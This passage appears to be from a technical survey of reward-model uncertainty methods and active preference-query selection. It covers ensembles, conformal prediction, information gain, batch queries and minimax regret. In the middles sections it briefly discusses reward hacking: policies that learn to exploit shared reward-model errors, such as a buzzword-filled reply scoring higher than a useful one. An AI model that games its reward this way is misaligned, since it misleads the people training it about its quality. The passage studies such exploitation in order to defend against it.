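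An ensemble's interval has no general guarantee of coverage. Its width depends on how much the members differ, so setting c to 2 may not give 95% coverage.

### A Laplace approximation for the last layer

The last layer of a reward model is a weighted sum of features, so the methods for linear rewards apply if the features stay fixed. With z for the features of a reply and ψᵢ for the difference in features in comparison i, the Laplace approximation, the same bell-shaped fit as for Gaussian processes, gives

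H = λI + p₁(1 − p₁)ψ₁ψ₁ᵀ + p₂(1 − p₂)ψ₂ψ₂ᵀ + …

and u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

The matrix H is the Fisher information plus a term λI from the prior. With 4,096 features, it has about 17 million entries, which fit easily in a laptop's memory. The method gives a reward and a standard deviation for any reply. The approximation to the posterior is good only if the features are adequate, the Bradley–Terry model holds, and there are enough answers to make the posterior roughly bell-shaped. The standard deviation doesn't include uncertainty about the features.

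*RewardUQ* leaves out the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to save computation. These factors are never above 0.25, so leaving them out treats every answer as at least four times as informative as it is. The resulting u is useful for comparing replies, but its absolute size means little without further calibration.

### Predicted quantiles

If people give numerical ratings, a network can also learn to predict their spread directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to output several quantiles for each reply. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that 90% of ratings should fall below. During training, a rating one point above this prediction adds 0.9 to the loss and a rating one point below adds 0.1, so the average loss is lowest when 90% of ratings are below the prediction. The median serves as the reward.

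The distance between two predicted quantiles mainly reflects how much ratings vary among replies that the network represents similarly. Because the network predicts both quantiles, the range between them can be too narrow for a reply unlike those in its training data.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects the width of an interval using ratings that the model hasn't trained on. In its simplest form, the procedure is:

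1. Train the reward model and set aside 99 rated replies for calibration.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error on each one.
3. Find the 90th smallest error, say 1.3.
4. For a new reply, report the predicted rating ± 1.3.

If the new reply comes from the same source as the calibration replies, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The chance that it is one of the 90 smallest is therefore 90%, even if the network is inaccurate or the replies don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 replies is equally likely. The guarantee applies only to the average over replies. For example, if a fifth of replies are hard, intervals that cover every easy reply and half the hard ones have 90% coverage.

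Pan and colleagues let the interval's width vary by calibrating how many neighbouring quantile bands it includes, rather than one fixed error. They prove that coverage approaches 90% for almost every kind of reply as the calibration data grows without limit, provided that the estimated quantiles converge to the true ones and the ratings cluster around a single peak.

Comparisons never show the reward itself, so they need an extra step. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first uses conformal prediction to find a set of likely answers to each new comparison. Suppose these sets contain the person's actual answer at least 98% of the time. The method then keeps every reward difference that gives the answers in the set a total probability of at least 80%. If the set contains only "A", A's reward must exceed B's by at least log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. If it contains both answers, every difference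 remains possible.

If the true difference were outside this range, the answer would fall outside the set more than 20% of the time. Answers fall outside the set at most 2% of the time overall, so the range misses the true difference in at most 2% / 20%, or 10%, of comparisons. This limit assumes exchangeability and a correct response model. If the real answer probabilities differ from the model's by two percentage points on average, the limit doubles to 20%.

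### How the methods compare

*RewardUQ* compares four methods: 20 small heads, eight adapters, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. The base models were general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which are versions of Qwen3 already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout need more computation, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They trained on three sets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons.

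The evaluation calls a prediction confident if the intervals for the two replies don't overlap. Combined with whether the model ranks the pair correctly, this gives four outcomes:

| Reply people preferred | Other reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ± 0.5 | 0 ± 0.5 | Confident and true |
| 1 ± 1 | 0 ± 1 | Unconfident and true |
| 0 ± 1 | 0.5 ± 1 | Unconfident and false |
| −1 ± 0.5 | 1 ± 0.5 | Confident and false |

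Suppose that in 100 comparisons these outcomes occur 40, 35, 20 and 5 times. The confident-true rate is 40%, the confident-false rate is 5% and the overall accuracy is 75%. The model is right in 40 of its 45 confident predictions, or 89%.

To rank models, *RewardUQ* combines the rates into one score:

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

CT and CF are the confident-true and confident-false rates, T is the accuracy and F is 1 − T. The example scores 0.40 / 0.80 − 0.05 / 0.40, or 0.375. If narrower intervals changed the four counts to 60, 15, 10 and 15, the score would still be 0.375, although confident mistakes would have tripled and only 80% of confident predictions would be right. A user who plans to act on confident predictions without checking them should look at CT and CF separately.

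Calibration has to be measured separately. Expected calibration error groups comparisons by predicted probability and averages the gap between the prediction and how often people chose that answer. If people choose A in 74% of the comparisons where the model predicts 80%, that group's gap is six points. Bound calibration error counts only how far the observed frequency falls outside the model's interval. If people choose A 72% of the time, an average upper limit of 70% gives an error of two points, and an upper limit of 90% gives none. Extremely wide intervals get a perfect score on this measure, so a useful evaluation also has to reward narrow ones.

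The Bayesian last layer had the highest score in most settings, but small heads did better when trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model frozen improved greatly when they started from a Skywork reward model. With general-purpose starting models, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change the features. Larger models scored better, but the gains shrank as size increased, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

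Calibration error was typically below 0.10 and bound error below 0.04, partly because the researchers chose settings that met calibration limits on separate data. Exceptions included a sharp rise in bound error for small heads on the 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers didn't train any language model against these rewards, so the results show only how the estimates behave on existing replies.

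### Does disagreement track error?

In 2022, Gleave and Irving found that a reward model could be well calibrated overall while its uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors. They trained ensembles of language models, with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on comparisons of text summaries. The ensemble's average probabilities matched people's choices well. They then tried three rules for selecting training comparisons by the model's uncertainty, including choosing those on which the ensemble's members disagreed most. A 417-million-parameter model learned no more from 4,096 comparisons selected this way than from 4,096 random ones.

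To find out why, they trained a model on all the human answers and used it in place of the person. They drew artificial answers from this model and trained new ensembles on them, so they could calculate each ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 explains roughly 13% of the variation. For roughly bell-shaped quantities, it also means that, of two comparisons, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

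They suspected the cause was that every ensemble member started from the same pretrained model. Christiano and colleagues had seen gains from a similar selection rule on most of their robotics and game tasks, where they trained each network from scratch. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) later confirmed that shared pretraining limits the diversity of reward models.

Results from 2026 conflict on how much it helps to select which comparisons to ask about. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit over random choice with models of up to 7 billion parameters, though it tested only one selection strategy. Zhao and Jun report consistent gains from choosing uncertain comparisons. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as a sixth of the annotations. Its new selection methods favour pairs with a large predicted difference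 in quality, so the reduction in annotations may not come from better estimates of where the model is wrong.

These successes show that Gleave and Irving's negative result about selection doesn't always hold, but they don't establish that disagreement is a good guide to error. A proof from 2026 shows why disagreement can fail.

### Errors that every member shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each member's error into a part that all members share and a part of its own. If these parts are independent, then with J members

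variance of the average's error = shared variance + individual variance / J

expected disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1) / J

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the members from their mean. Suppose the shared variance is 1 and the individual variance is 0.01. Five members then show a disagreement of only 0.008, while the variance of their average's error is 1.002. Adding members barely helps. When the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98.

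Only outside evidence, such as people's ratings, can reveal an error that all the members share. If every member scores long replies two points too high, the scores are the same as if long replies really were two points better. A stronger AI judge is an imperfect substitute for people, because random noise in its ratings looks like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that using two judges with independent errors can remove this distortion.

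### What happens when a system maximises the reward

Suppose a language model writes several equally good replies to a prompt, and the reward model's errors follow independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The interval ± 1.96 contains the true reward of 95% of replies. If the system then picks the reply with the highest reward, it also picks the one with the largest positive error:

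| Replies to choose from | Average error of the chosen reply | Chance that its interval contains the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 8% |

The chosen reply is no longer exchangeable with the calibration replies, even though the source of the replies hasn't changed. Real replies differ in quality, which reduces the effect. Afrin and Shihab prove that, after allowing for any constant error on the prompt, the average overstatement is at most √(2v log K), where K is the number of replies and v is the variance of the error. Their corresponding bound for a single choice implies that a margin of 3.9 standard deviations of the error is enough for 95% confidence with 100 replies. This requires errors with no heavier tails than a bell curve, and v must include the shared error that can't be measured from disagreement.

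Training a policy on the reward changes which replies it writes. A 90% interval may miss the true reward for one ordinary reply in ten, and the reward model could overestimate the reward for all of those replies. If training teaches the policy to write only such replies, coverage falls from 90% to zero without any change to the reward model. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts of this kind may make their intervals unreliable.

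### Using the intervals in training

One response is to lower the reward of uncertain replies. Hahami and colleagues show that several common rules are versions of one formula:

cautious reward = −b × log(average of e^(−r/b) over the members)

Suppose eight members give a reply a reward of 10 and the other two give it 0. The result is the average, 8, when b is very large, 5.9 when b = 5, and the lowest reward, 0, when b is close to zero. The popular rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average is exact for a bell-shaped distribution, but in this example at b = 1 it gives −0.9, which is lower than any member's reward. The paper is theoretical and leaves open which rule works best in practice. None of these rules helps when all ten members wrongly give a reply 10.

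Pan and colleagues instead reduce the influence of uncertain replies on training. In the common method they modify, the language model writes a group of replies, and training favours each according to how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's average. In their example, a repetitive reply full of buzzwords gets a reward of 20 and a useful one gets 8. The group's average is 9, so training encourages the buzzwords and discourages the useful reply. Their correction multiplies each reply's influence by

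signal variance / (signal variance + the reply's noise variance)

where the noise variance comes from the width of its interval. With a signal variance of 4 and a noise variance of 36, the reply keeps a tenth of its influence.

The main experiments tested the intervals on existing ratings. Among the half of replies with the narrowest intervals, the model explained 54% of the variation in ratings on one dataset, 79% on another and 98.5% on a third. The best competing methods explained 53%, 77% and 95.5%. These gains don't show that the correction stops a language model from exploiting the reward.

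Other experiments did train language models and found small improvements. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave training comparisons more weight when conformal prediction rated both answers as reliable. Scores from an AI judge rose by 0.3 to 1.6 points out of 100 across three models and three datasets. *LatentCP-DPO* trains a model for the worst case within its reward ranges. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this made the sets of plausible rankings 2.8% smaller, and pairwise accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for ordinary training. The paper also proves that training for the worst case can introduce a bias that adding more unlabelled prompts cannot remove.

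A more direct remedy is to calibrate on the replies the system will use. If the system picks the best of 100 replies, people can rate a sample of its picks, and an interval calibrated on those ratings is valid for future picks on similar prompts. This also works for a trained policy, but each further round of training changes its replies, so people must rate a new sample.

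## Choosing questions that tell the most about the reward

Asking the same question repeatedly leaves parts of the reward function unknown, however many answers a program collects. A program can avoid these gaps by choosing its own questions. To do this, it needs a selection rule that estimates how useful each question will be before the person answers it. This rule is called an acquisition function.

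### One question at a time

The usual approach is greedy, which means that the program picks the best next question and doesn't plan beyond it:

1. Draw a sample of weight vectors from the current posterior.
2. Use them to score every candidate query.
3. Ask the query with the highest score.
4. Update the posterior with the answer and repeat.

With 100 weight vectors and 500,000 candidate queries, this takes 50 million answer probabilities per question, which is manageable. Planning the whole sequence is far harder, because the best choice for each question depends on all the earlier answers. A plan for ten questions with two possible answers each must therefore specify 1,023 questions, one for every possible history of answers. With 500,000 candidates for each, the number of possible plans has more than 5,800 digits. Finding the best sequence is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm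 solves every case in a reasonable time.

### Volume removal

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues chose queries by a rule called volume removal. The volume is the total probability of all the weight vectors, which starts at 1. When the person chooses A, the program applies Bayes' rule but doesn't rescale the results, so the total falls to the average likelihood of "A". The rest is the volume removed. The person might choose B instead, so the score uses the smaller of the two possible removals:

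score = min(E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)])

E is an average over the current posterior. The two answers' probabilities add up to 1, so the volume that "A" removes equals the predicted probability of "B". The score is therefore the predicted probability of the less likely answer, which can't exceed 0.5.

If people never made mistakes, the highest-scoring query would cut the remaining possibilities in half, like a good question in the game of twenty questions.

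In the driving experiments described in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), each query showed two ways for an orange car to drive near a white one. The program chose where the cars started, what the white car did and how the orange car responded in each version. The five features were the orange car's distance from the road's edges, its position in the lane, its speed, its heading and its closeness to the white car. An artificial user with known weights answered the queries, so Sadigh could measure the average cosine similarity between the posterior draws and the true weights.

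The full method learned significantly faster than two alternative methods, with p-values below 0.0001 for both comparisons. The first alternative set up a random scene, drew two weight vectors from the posterior and showed the best trajectory under each. The second used volume removal but searched a fixed sample of queries instead of designing new ones. The tests used 2,000 pairs of measurements, and if many came from successive queries in the same runs, the p-values overstate the certainty.

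Designing new queries helped only because trajectories are complicated. In a further test, the program could pick any feature difference directly, without finding two trajectories that produced it. Choosing queries by volume removal still helped, but searching a fixed sample worked as well as designing new ones.

Sadigh also ran a study with real people, who answered ten queries each. They preferred driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered versions of those weights. But most participants ended up with very similar weights, so the study doesn't show that the method can learn an individual's taste. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the features and the simulator. The participants' shared starting distribution may also have contributed, since ten answers can change it only a limited amount.

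### Why identical options get the top score

If the program shows the person the same trajectory twice, they choose each copy half the time whatever their weights are, so the answer contains no information about the weights. Yet volume removal gives this query the highest possible score, because the predicted probability of each answer is 0.5.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for any number of options K, a query made of K copies of one trajectory maximizes the expected volume removed. This volume is 1 minus the sum of the squared predicted probabilities of the answers. Because those probabilities add up to 1, the sum of their squares is smallest, at 1/K, when all the answers are equally likely, as they always are when the options are identical.

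Volume removal worked in the driving experiments anyway. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that this is because the computer's search usually gets stuck before it finds the highest-scoring query. It settles on a query that scores better than its neighbours, and that query may be quite informative.

Options that aren't identical can still be too similar to tell apart. In one of the paper's examples, a robot that clears plates has to learn how fast to move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. A question that splits this range in half offers the person a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. An error-free answer would rule out half the range, but few people could see the difference.

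### Information gain

A better score also accounts for how unsure the person would be. It uses entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The information gain of a query is then

information gain = H(E[P(A | w)]) − E[H(P(A | w))]

The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the person's weights. A query scores highly when the program can't predict the answer but the person would answer confidently.

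For the delivery robot's first query, with a feature difference of (2, −2), the probability of answering "A" is 0.881, 0.119 and 0.5 under the three candidates. The average is 0.5, so the program's uncertainty is 1 bit. The person's uncertainty is 0.527 bits under both Speed only and Clearance only and 1 bit under Balanced, an average of 0.685 bits. The information gain is 1 − 0.685, or about 0.32 bits.

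This equals the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior. Three equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1.585 bits. After either answer, the probabilities are 0.59, 0.08 and 0.33 in some order, and the entropy is 1.270 bits, again 0.32 bits lower.

The two selection rules score four possible queries as follows:

| Feature difference, A minus B | P(A), Speed only | P(A), Clearance only | P(A), Balanced | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
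|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| (0, 0), identical trajectories | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (4, −4) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| (2, 2) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Volume removal gives the first three queries the same score, because it uses only the average of the candidates' predictions. Information gain gives the identical pair the lowest possible score. It scores (4, −4) higher than (2, −2) because people who care about one feature answer more consistently when the difference is larger. Both rules give the last query a low score, because A is better on both features and almost everyone would choose it.

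Information gain takes no more work to calculate, up to a constant factor. The program draws M weight vectors from the posterior and replaces each average in the formula with an average over those draws.

The preference for easy questions weakens as learning proceeds. When the posterior is narrow, information gain is approximately

0.72 × p(1 − p) × ψᵀΣψ

where ψ is the feature difference, p is the chance of "A" and Σ is the covariance of the weights, which records how much they still vary. The factor p(1 − p) also appears in Fisher information and is largest when the person is torn between the options. Suppose only the weights (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) remain, each with a probability of one half. The easy query (2, 2) now scores zero, since both candidates predict the same answer with the same probability. The query (2, −2) scores 0.03 bits, even though the person would pick the option they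 really prefer only 60% of the time. If the robot could show a difference of (10, −10), the score would be 0.47 bits and the person would choose correctly 88% of the time. Late in learning, then, the questions stay easy only if the robot can show large enough trade-offs.

Information gain also treats all uncertainty about the weights as equally worth removing. Ellis and colleagues object that some of this uncertainty doesn't affect what the robot does. *Active Preference Learning* (2020) selects questions by regret instead.

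### How close greedy selection comes to the best plan

Asking the delivery robot's first query a second time would give 0.20 bits, compared with 0.32 the first time. If each answer depends only on its query and the person's weights, a question gives no more information, on average, after other questions than before them. Mathematicians call this kind of diminishing returns submodularity, and it limits how much a greedy program can lose by not looking ahead.

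Bıyık and colleagues prove that greedy selection with ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best sequence gathers at least 1 − ε times as much information. It gathers at least 63% as much with the same number of questions, and at least 95% with three times as many. The theorem assumes that the program picks from a finite set of questions and calculates every score exactly. The response model must also be right, because otherwise the scores measure information that the answers don't contain.

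Sadigh proves a similar guarantee for volume removal, but it covers only how much volume the questions remove, not how much their answers reveal about the reward. Ten questions with identical options would remove 99.9% of the volume and leave the posterior unchanged.

The theorem about information gain compares greedy selection with the best list of questions fixed in advance. A plan that takes the answers into account can do better than any fixed list, and this causes a problem when the program has to decide whether to stop.

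### When to stop asking

Each question costs the person time and effort. Bıyık and colleagues give every query Q a cost c(Q), in the same units as information, and have the program look for the query with the highest net value:

net value = information gain − c(Q)

The program stops when even the best query has a negative net value. Suppose the delivery robot can ask only its first query, and the net value of each question is its gain minus 0.25 bits. The robot asks once, for a gain of 0.32 bits, and then stops because a second answer would add only 0.20 bits.

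The argument for the rule uses diminishing returns, meaning that no question adds more information later, on average, than it would now. The total information from several questions is the sum of what each one adds to those before it. So if every question has a negative net value now (its cost exceeds the value of its information), any series of questions also has a negative net value. If some question has a net value of at least zero, asking it loses nothing on average.

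This argument assumes that the later questions are fixed. When they aren't, the rule can stop too early. Suppose half of all users want the delivery robot to take the corridor and half want it to take the lift. Corridor users also care which side of the corridor the robot keeps to, and lift users care whether it waits for an empty lift. Each group is evenly split on its own detail and doesn't care about the other group's. The program can ask about the route, where the two options differ in reward by 2, or about either detail, where they differ by 4 for the users who care about it.

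Asking about the route gives 0.47 bits. Asking about one of the details gives 0.44, since half of users would answer at random. If the rule subtracts 0.5 bits for each question, the program asks nothing. But the answer about the route shows which detail is probably worth asking about, and a second question about that detail then gives 0.77 bits. The two questions together give 1.24 bits, more than the 1 bit subtracted for asking them. Looking two questions ahead would fix this example but would take much more computation.

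The designer also has to set the cost of each question, which could represent the time a person needs to answer or how many similar questions they have already seen. Bıyık and colleagues tested a cost that favours questions in which one feature differs much more than the others, because people may find these easier to interpret. They used 100 simulated users to find the overall level of cost at which the program would stop once the learned weights had levelled off. With 100 new simulated users, the program stopped close to the best point in all four test environments. Setting the level this way required the simulated users' true weights, so with real people a designer would have to choose it by judgement or from earlier studies.

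### Tests with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two selection rules in four simulated environments: an abstract system whose state follows linear equations, a car driving near another car, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches for a target among obstacles. For each environment, they generated 500,000 queries from random actions and drew 100 sets of true weights at random. Simulated users with those weights answered queries according to the Bradley–Terry model.

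Information gain recovered the weights faster than volume removal in every environment, as measured by average cosine similarity. This was also true when users could answer "about equal", which stops volume removal from favouring identical options, so the advantage doesn't come only from avoiding those options. Repeating the comparison in three of the environments without the fixed pool of queries gave the same result.

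The simulated users also made fewer mistakes when questions were chosen by information gain, especially early on, when a wrong answer can make later questions less useful. But they made only slightly fewer mistakes than with random questions. Random pairs of trajectories are often easy to tell apart, so information gain's advantage over random questions must come mostly from choosing questions that reveal more about the reward.

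These simulated users all followed the response model that the program assumes, which is the most favourable case for a rule that relies on that model. The researchers therefore tested real people too, 15 with the driving and tossing simulations and 12 with a real Fetch robot. The participants first ranked plain-language descriptions of the features, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions in each environment, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one.

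After each question, participants rated from 1 to 7 how easy it was to choose. In all three environments, they found the questions chosen by information gain easier than those chosen by volume removal (p < 0.005). They also said whether they could tell the options apart. Volume removal produced several questions with options they could not tell apart, which information gain largely avoided. This difference was significant in the two simulations but not with the real robot.

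At the end of the two simulations, participants saw the best trajectory under each of their two learned rewards. They rated how much they agreed that the information gain trajectory matched their preferences better, and on average they agreed (p < 0.05). This result is the most important because it concerns what the robot would do, but it is less secure than the others. Each person gave only one rating per environment, and people tend to agree with statements put to them, which would favour information gain if the statement always named its trajectory first. The evidence also comes only from simulations, because finding the real robot's best trajectory would have taken too much computation.

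### Asking several questions at once

Choosing one question at a time keeps the person waiting, and participants in the study by Palan and colleagues complained about the speed. A program can instead choose a batch of questions and update its estimate of the reward only after the person has answered them all. Several people with similar preferences can also share a batch and answer at the same time.

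In five simulated tasks in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018), the program took an average of 79 to 189 seconds per query when it designed queries one at a time, and 4 to 6 seconds when it chose them in batches of ten. This comparison overstates the benefit of batching, because the batch methods picked from queries generated beforehand, while the other method had to design each one. Picking single queries from a pregenerated set would also save some time, although the program would still have to sample its posterior after every answer.

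The queries in a good batch are informative and different from each other. The ten queries with the highest individual scores usually make a poor batch because they tend to be near-copies. Two copies of the delivery robot's first query give 0.52 bits together, but would give 0.63 if their information added up. Near-copies do more harm when there are many features, because each one takes the place of a question about something else.

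The ideal solution is to calculate the information gain of each possible batch as a whole. But Biyik and colleagues point out that there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten queries from only 200, and each batch of ten has 1,024 possible sets of answers. Practical methods start with the highest-scoring queries and use shortcuts to spread the batch out:

- **Medoids:** group the queries by their feature differences and take the most central query in each group.
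- **Boundary medoids:** do the same, using only the queries on the outer edge of the set.
- **Successive elimination:** find the two most similar queries, discard the one with the lower score, and repeat until ten remain.

Bıyık and Sadigh compared these three shortcuts with a batch of the top-scoring questions in a simple simulated system. All three learned significantly faster than the top-scoring batch, and successive elimination did best on average. Choosing one question at a time needed fewer answers than any batch method, as expected, since each choice could use every earlier answer. But in the lunar landing and tossing tasks, it did worse than the batch methods. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that its search for new questions got stuck on poor ones, whereas the batch methods picked from a large sample.

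In 2024, Biyik and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain in these methods and added one based on determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour varied sets. For a batch of two queries with information gains q₁ and q₂, the probability is proportional to

q₁² × q₂² × (1 − S²)

where S is their similarity, which is 1 for identical feature differences and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Two queries that each score 0.5 bits but have a similarity of 0.95 get a value of 0.006. Replacing one of them with a 0.3-bit query whose similarity to the other is 0.2 raises the value to 0.022. Finding the most probable batch of ten is itself NP-hard, so the program adds queries one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the value most. In the researchers' experiments, this method learned better than the simpler shortcuts.

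The similarity formula, as written, can treat the same question as two very different queries. Swapping the labels A and B, for example, turns a feature difference of (2, −2) into (−2, 2). To avoid this, a program should order the options in every query by the same rule before measuring similarity, or compare each query with both orderings of the others.

Theory gives only a loose bound on how well batches work. Bıyık and Sadigh prove that, with batches of ten, some of their methods remove at least 95% as much volume as the best strategy, but only after about 30 times as many questions. The proof assumes that nine in every ten questions achieve nothing, so real performance should be much better. They also suggest starting with small batches and making them larger over time, because early answers change the posterior most.

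Bıyık and Sadigh then had ten people answer 150 queries chosen by successive elimination. About 70 were enough to produce safe and sensible driving, and about 100 were enough for reasonable tossing. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many questions the method saved. Most of the drivers had similar weights, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. The estimates of those two users' weights remained less certain than the others.

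## Choosing questions for what the reward will be used for

Ellis and colleagues object to choosing questions by information gain because many different reward weights lead to the same behaviour. A question that only distinguishes between such weights does not change what the robot does.

Imagine that people judge the delivery robot in a simulator where bicycles stand in the corridor, but the real building has no bicycles. Half of users care more about speed and half more about clearance. Independently of that, half want the robot to keep away from bicycles and half want it to squeeze past them. For every user, the two options differ in reward by 2 in a question about speed and clearance, and by 4 in a question about bicycles. The information gain is 0.47 bits for the first question and 0.87 bits for the second, so the program asks about bicycles, although the answer can't affect any delivery.

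Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, show how common this kind of redundancy is. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a simulated car and compared each with one user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly over the possible range, but the errors in the resulting paths took only a few distinct values because large groups of weights produced nearly the same path.

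### Minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier avoid the problem by asking only about rewards that could change the policy. Their method keeps a lower and an upper bound on the reward for each action in each situation, instead of using probabilities. A policy's maximum regret is its largest regret under any reward function within the bounds. The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret any policy can achieve.

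If the minimax regret is 2, the policy that achieves it can't lose more than 2, provided that the bounds are right. Suppose the delivery robot must commit to one of three routes:

| Route | Bounds on its reward | Worst case for this route | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 4 to 8 | Corridor 4, lift 6 | 2 |
| Lift | 5 to 6 | Lift 5, corridor 8 | 3 |
| Yard | −10 to 3 | Yard −10, corridor 8 | 18 |

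The robot takes the corridor. Under a more pessimistic rule, called maximin, it would take the lift, because the lift has the highest worst-case reward of the three routes. Under minimax regret, a low reward counts against a route only if another route would do better under the same reward function.

The program reduces the regret by asking bound queries, such as "Is the corridor worth at least 6?" The answer raises the lower bound or lowers the upper one. The program can also phrase the question as a standard gamble.

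The simplest way to choose a bound query is to halve the largest gap. Here that means asking about the yard, which is pointless because the yard is worth at most 3 and the corridor at least 4. Regan and Boutilier's "current solution" rule multiplies each gap by how often the action occurs in the minimax policy or in the policy that would beat it in the worst case, using the larger of the two frequencies. The yard occurs in neither policy, so the program asks about the corridor. If the answer is yes, the corridor is certainly a best route. If the answer is no, the corridor is worth between 4 and 6, and the robot switches to the lift, with a maximum regret of 1.

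On 20 random tasks with 50 unknown rewards each, the current-solution rule needed fewer than 100 questions on average to prove that a policy was optimal. It found a near-optimal policy within 50 questions, and the remaining questions served to prove optimality. By the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. Halving the largest gap cut the total length to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger task, dividing computing resources between two servers, the current-solution rule asked about only 12% of the 900 combinations of situation and action.

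The method assumes every answer is correct, so a mistaken "yes" about the corridor would permanently exclude the true reward. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. Computing the exact minimax regret becomes slow as the number of situations grows, though their faster approximation was off by well under 10% on average.

### Comparing the best trajectories of two rewards

Wilde and colleagues bring regret into a method that tolerates mistakes. Their program draws a sample of weight vectors, finds the best trajectory under each one, and looks for two plausible vectors that would serve each other badly. It then shows the person those two best trajectories. For weight vectors a and b, with best trajectories ξₐ and ξ_b, a version of the score is

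score = p(a) × p(b) × [Rₐ(ξₐ) − Rₐ(ξ_b) + R_b(ξ_b) − R_b(ξₐ)]

where p is the posterior probability. The first difference is the regret if the person's weights are a and the robot learns b, and the second is the regret in the reverse case. This is how Ellis and colleagues write the rule. Wilde and colleagues measure regret as a ratio instead of a difference.

Suppose the delivery robot can choose between a fast trip with features (10, 0), a careful one with (0, 10) and a steady one with (8, 8). These are the best trips under Speed only, Clearance only and Balanced, respectively. Mistaking Speed only for Clearance only loses 10 units of reward, and so does the reverse mistake, for a total of 20. For Balanced and either of the other candidates, the two losses total 6.2. The three candidates start out equally likely, so the program first asks about the fast and careful trips, where the total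 loss is larger. If the person picks the fast trip, Clearance only becomes very unlikely, and the next question compares the fast trip with the steady one.

Wilde and colleagues compared the maximum regret rule with information gain on three simulated tasks, with 200 runs of ten questions each. On a driving task with four features, information gain recovered the weights more accurately, but the two methods produced equally good driving. On a version with 12 features, information gain made little progress after the sixth question. After ten questions, its median path was about 5% worse than the best one, and many runs were much worse. With maximum regret, three quarters of the runs produced paths very close to the best one after eight questions.

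The third task had 19 weights, most of them for areas of a building that a user might want a robot to use or avoid. Neither method recovered the weights well, but maximum regret found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions. Information gain still failed badly in some runs after eight.

The simulated users also made fewer mistakes with maximum-regret questions. In the four-feature driving task, they had a 94% chance of choosing the better path, compared with 84% for information gain. The rule doesn't consider how hard a question is, but two trajectories with high regret for each other differ a lot in reward for anyone whose weights resemble a or b. Someone in between may still find the choice hard. For example, a Balanced user would be indifferent between the fast and careful trips.

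Questions chosen for one task may not teach the robot what it needs for another. In the driving tasks, a low path error in one scene predicted low path errors in new scenes. The correlation was 0.92 with four features and 0.80 with 12. Weight error predicted them much less well, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.27. In the building, neither error predicted performance on routes between new start and end points, because each weight concerned a single area and a robot that never crosses an area learns nothing about it. A designer who expects new routes should therefore include them when choosing questions.

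The rule also requires a planner that can find the best trajectory for any weights, which takes a lot of computation for complicated robots. Tung and colleagues design the scene as well as the trajectories, which requires an even larger search. In their user study, people found the resulting questions easier to answer and reported a lower mental workload.

### Asking until the plausible rewards agree

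Ellis and colleagues turn their estimate of expected agreement into a selection rule. The designer chooses the measure of agreement f, and the program asks the question after which two random draws from the posterior should agree best. For a query Q, the score is

score(Q) = sum over answers q of E[P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(R_w, R_w′)] / E[P(q | w)]

where w and w′ are independent draws from the current posterior. The two probabilities in the numerator give more weight to pairs of rewards that both predict the answer. The program therefore doesn't have to draw a new posterior sample for every possible answer to every candidate question, which would be far too slow.

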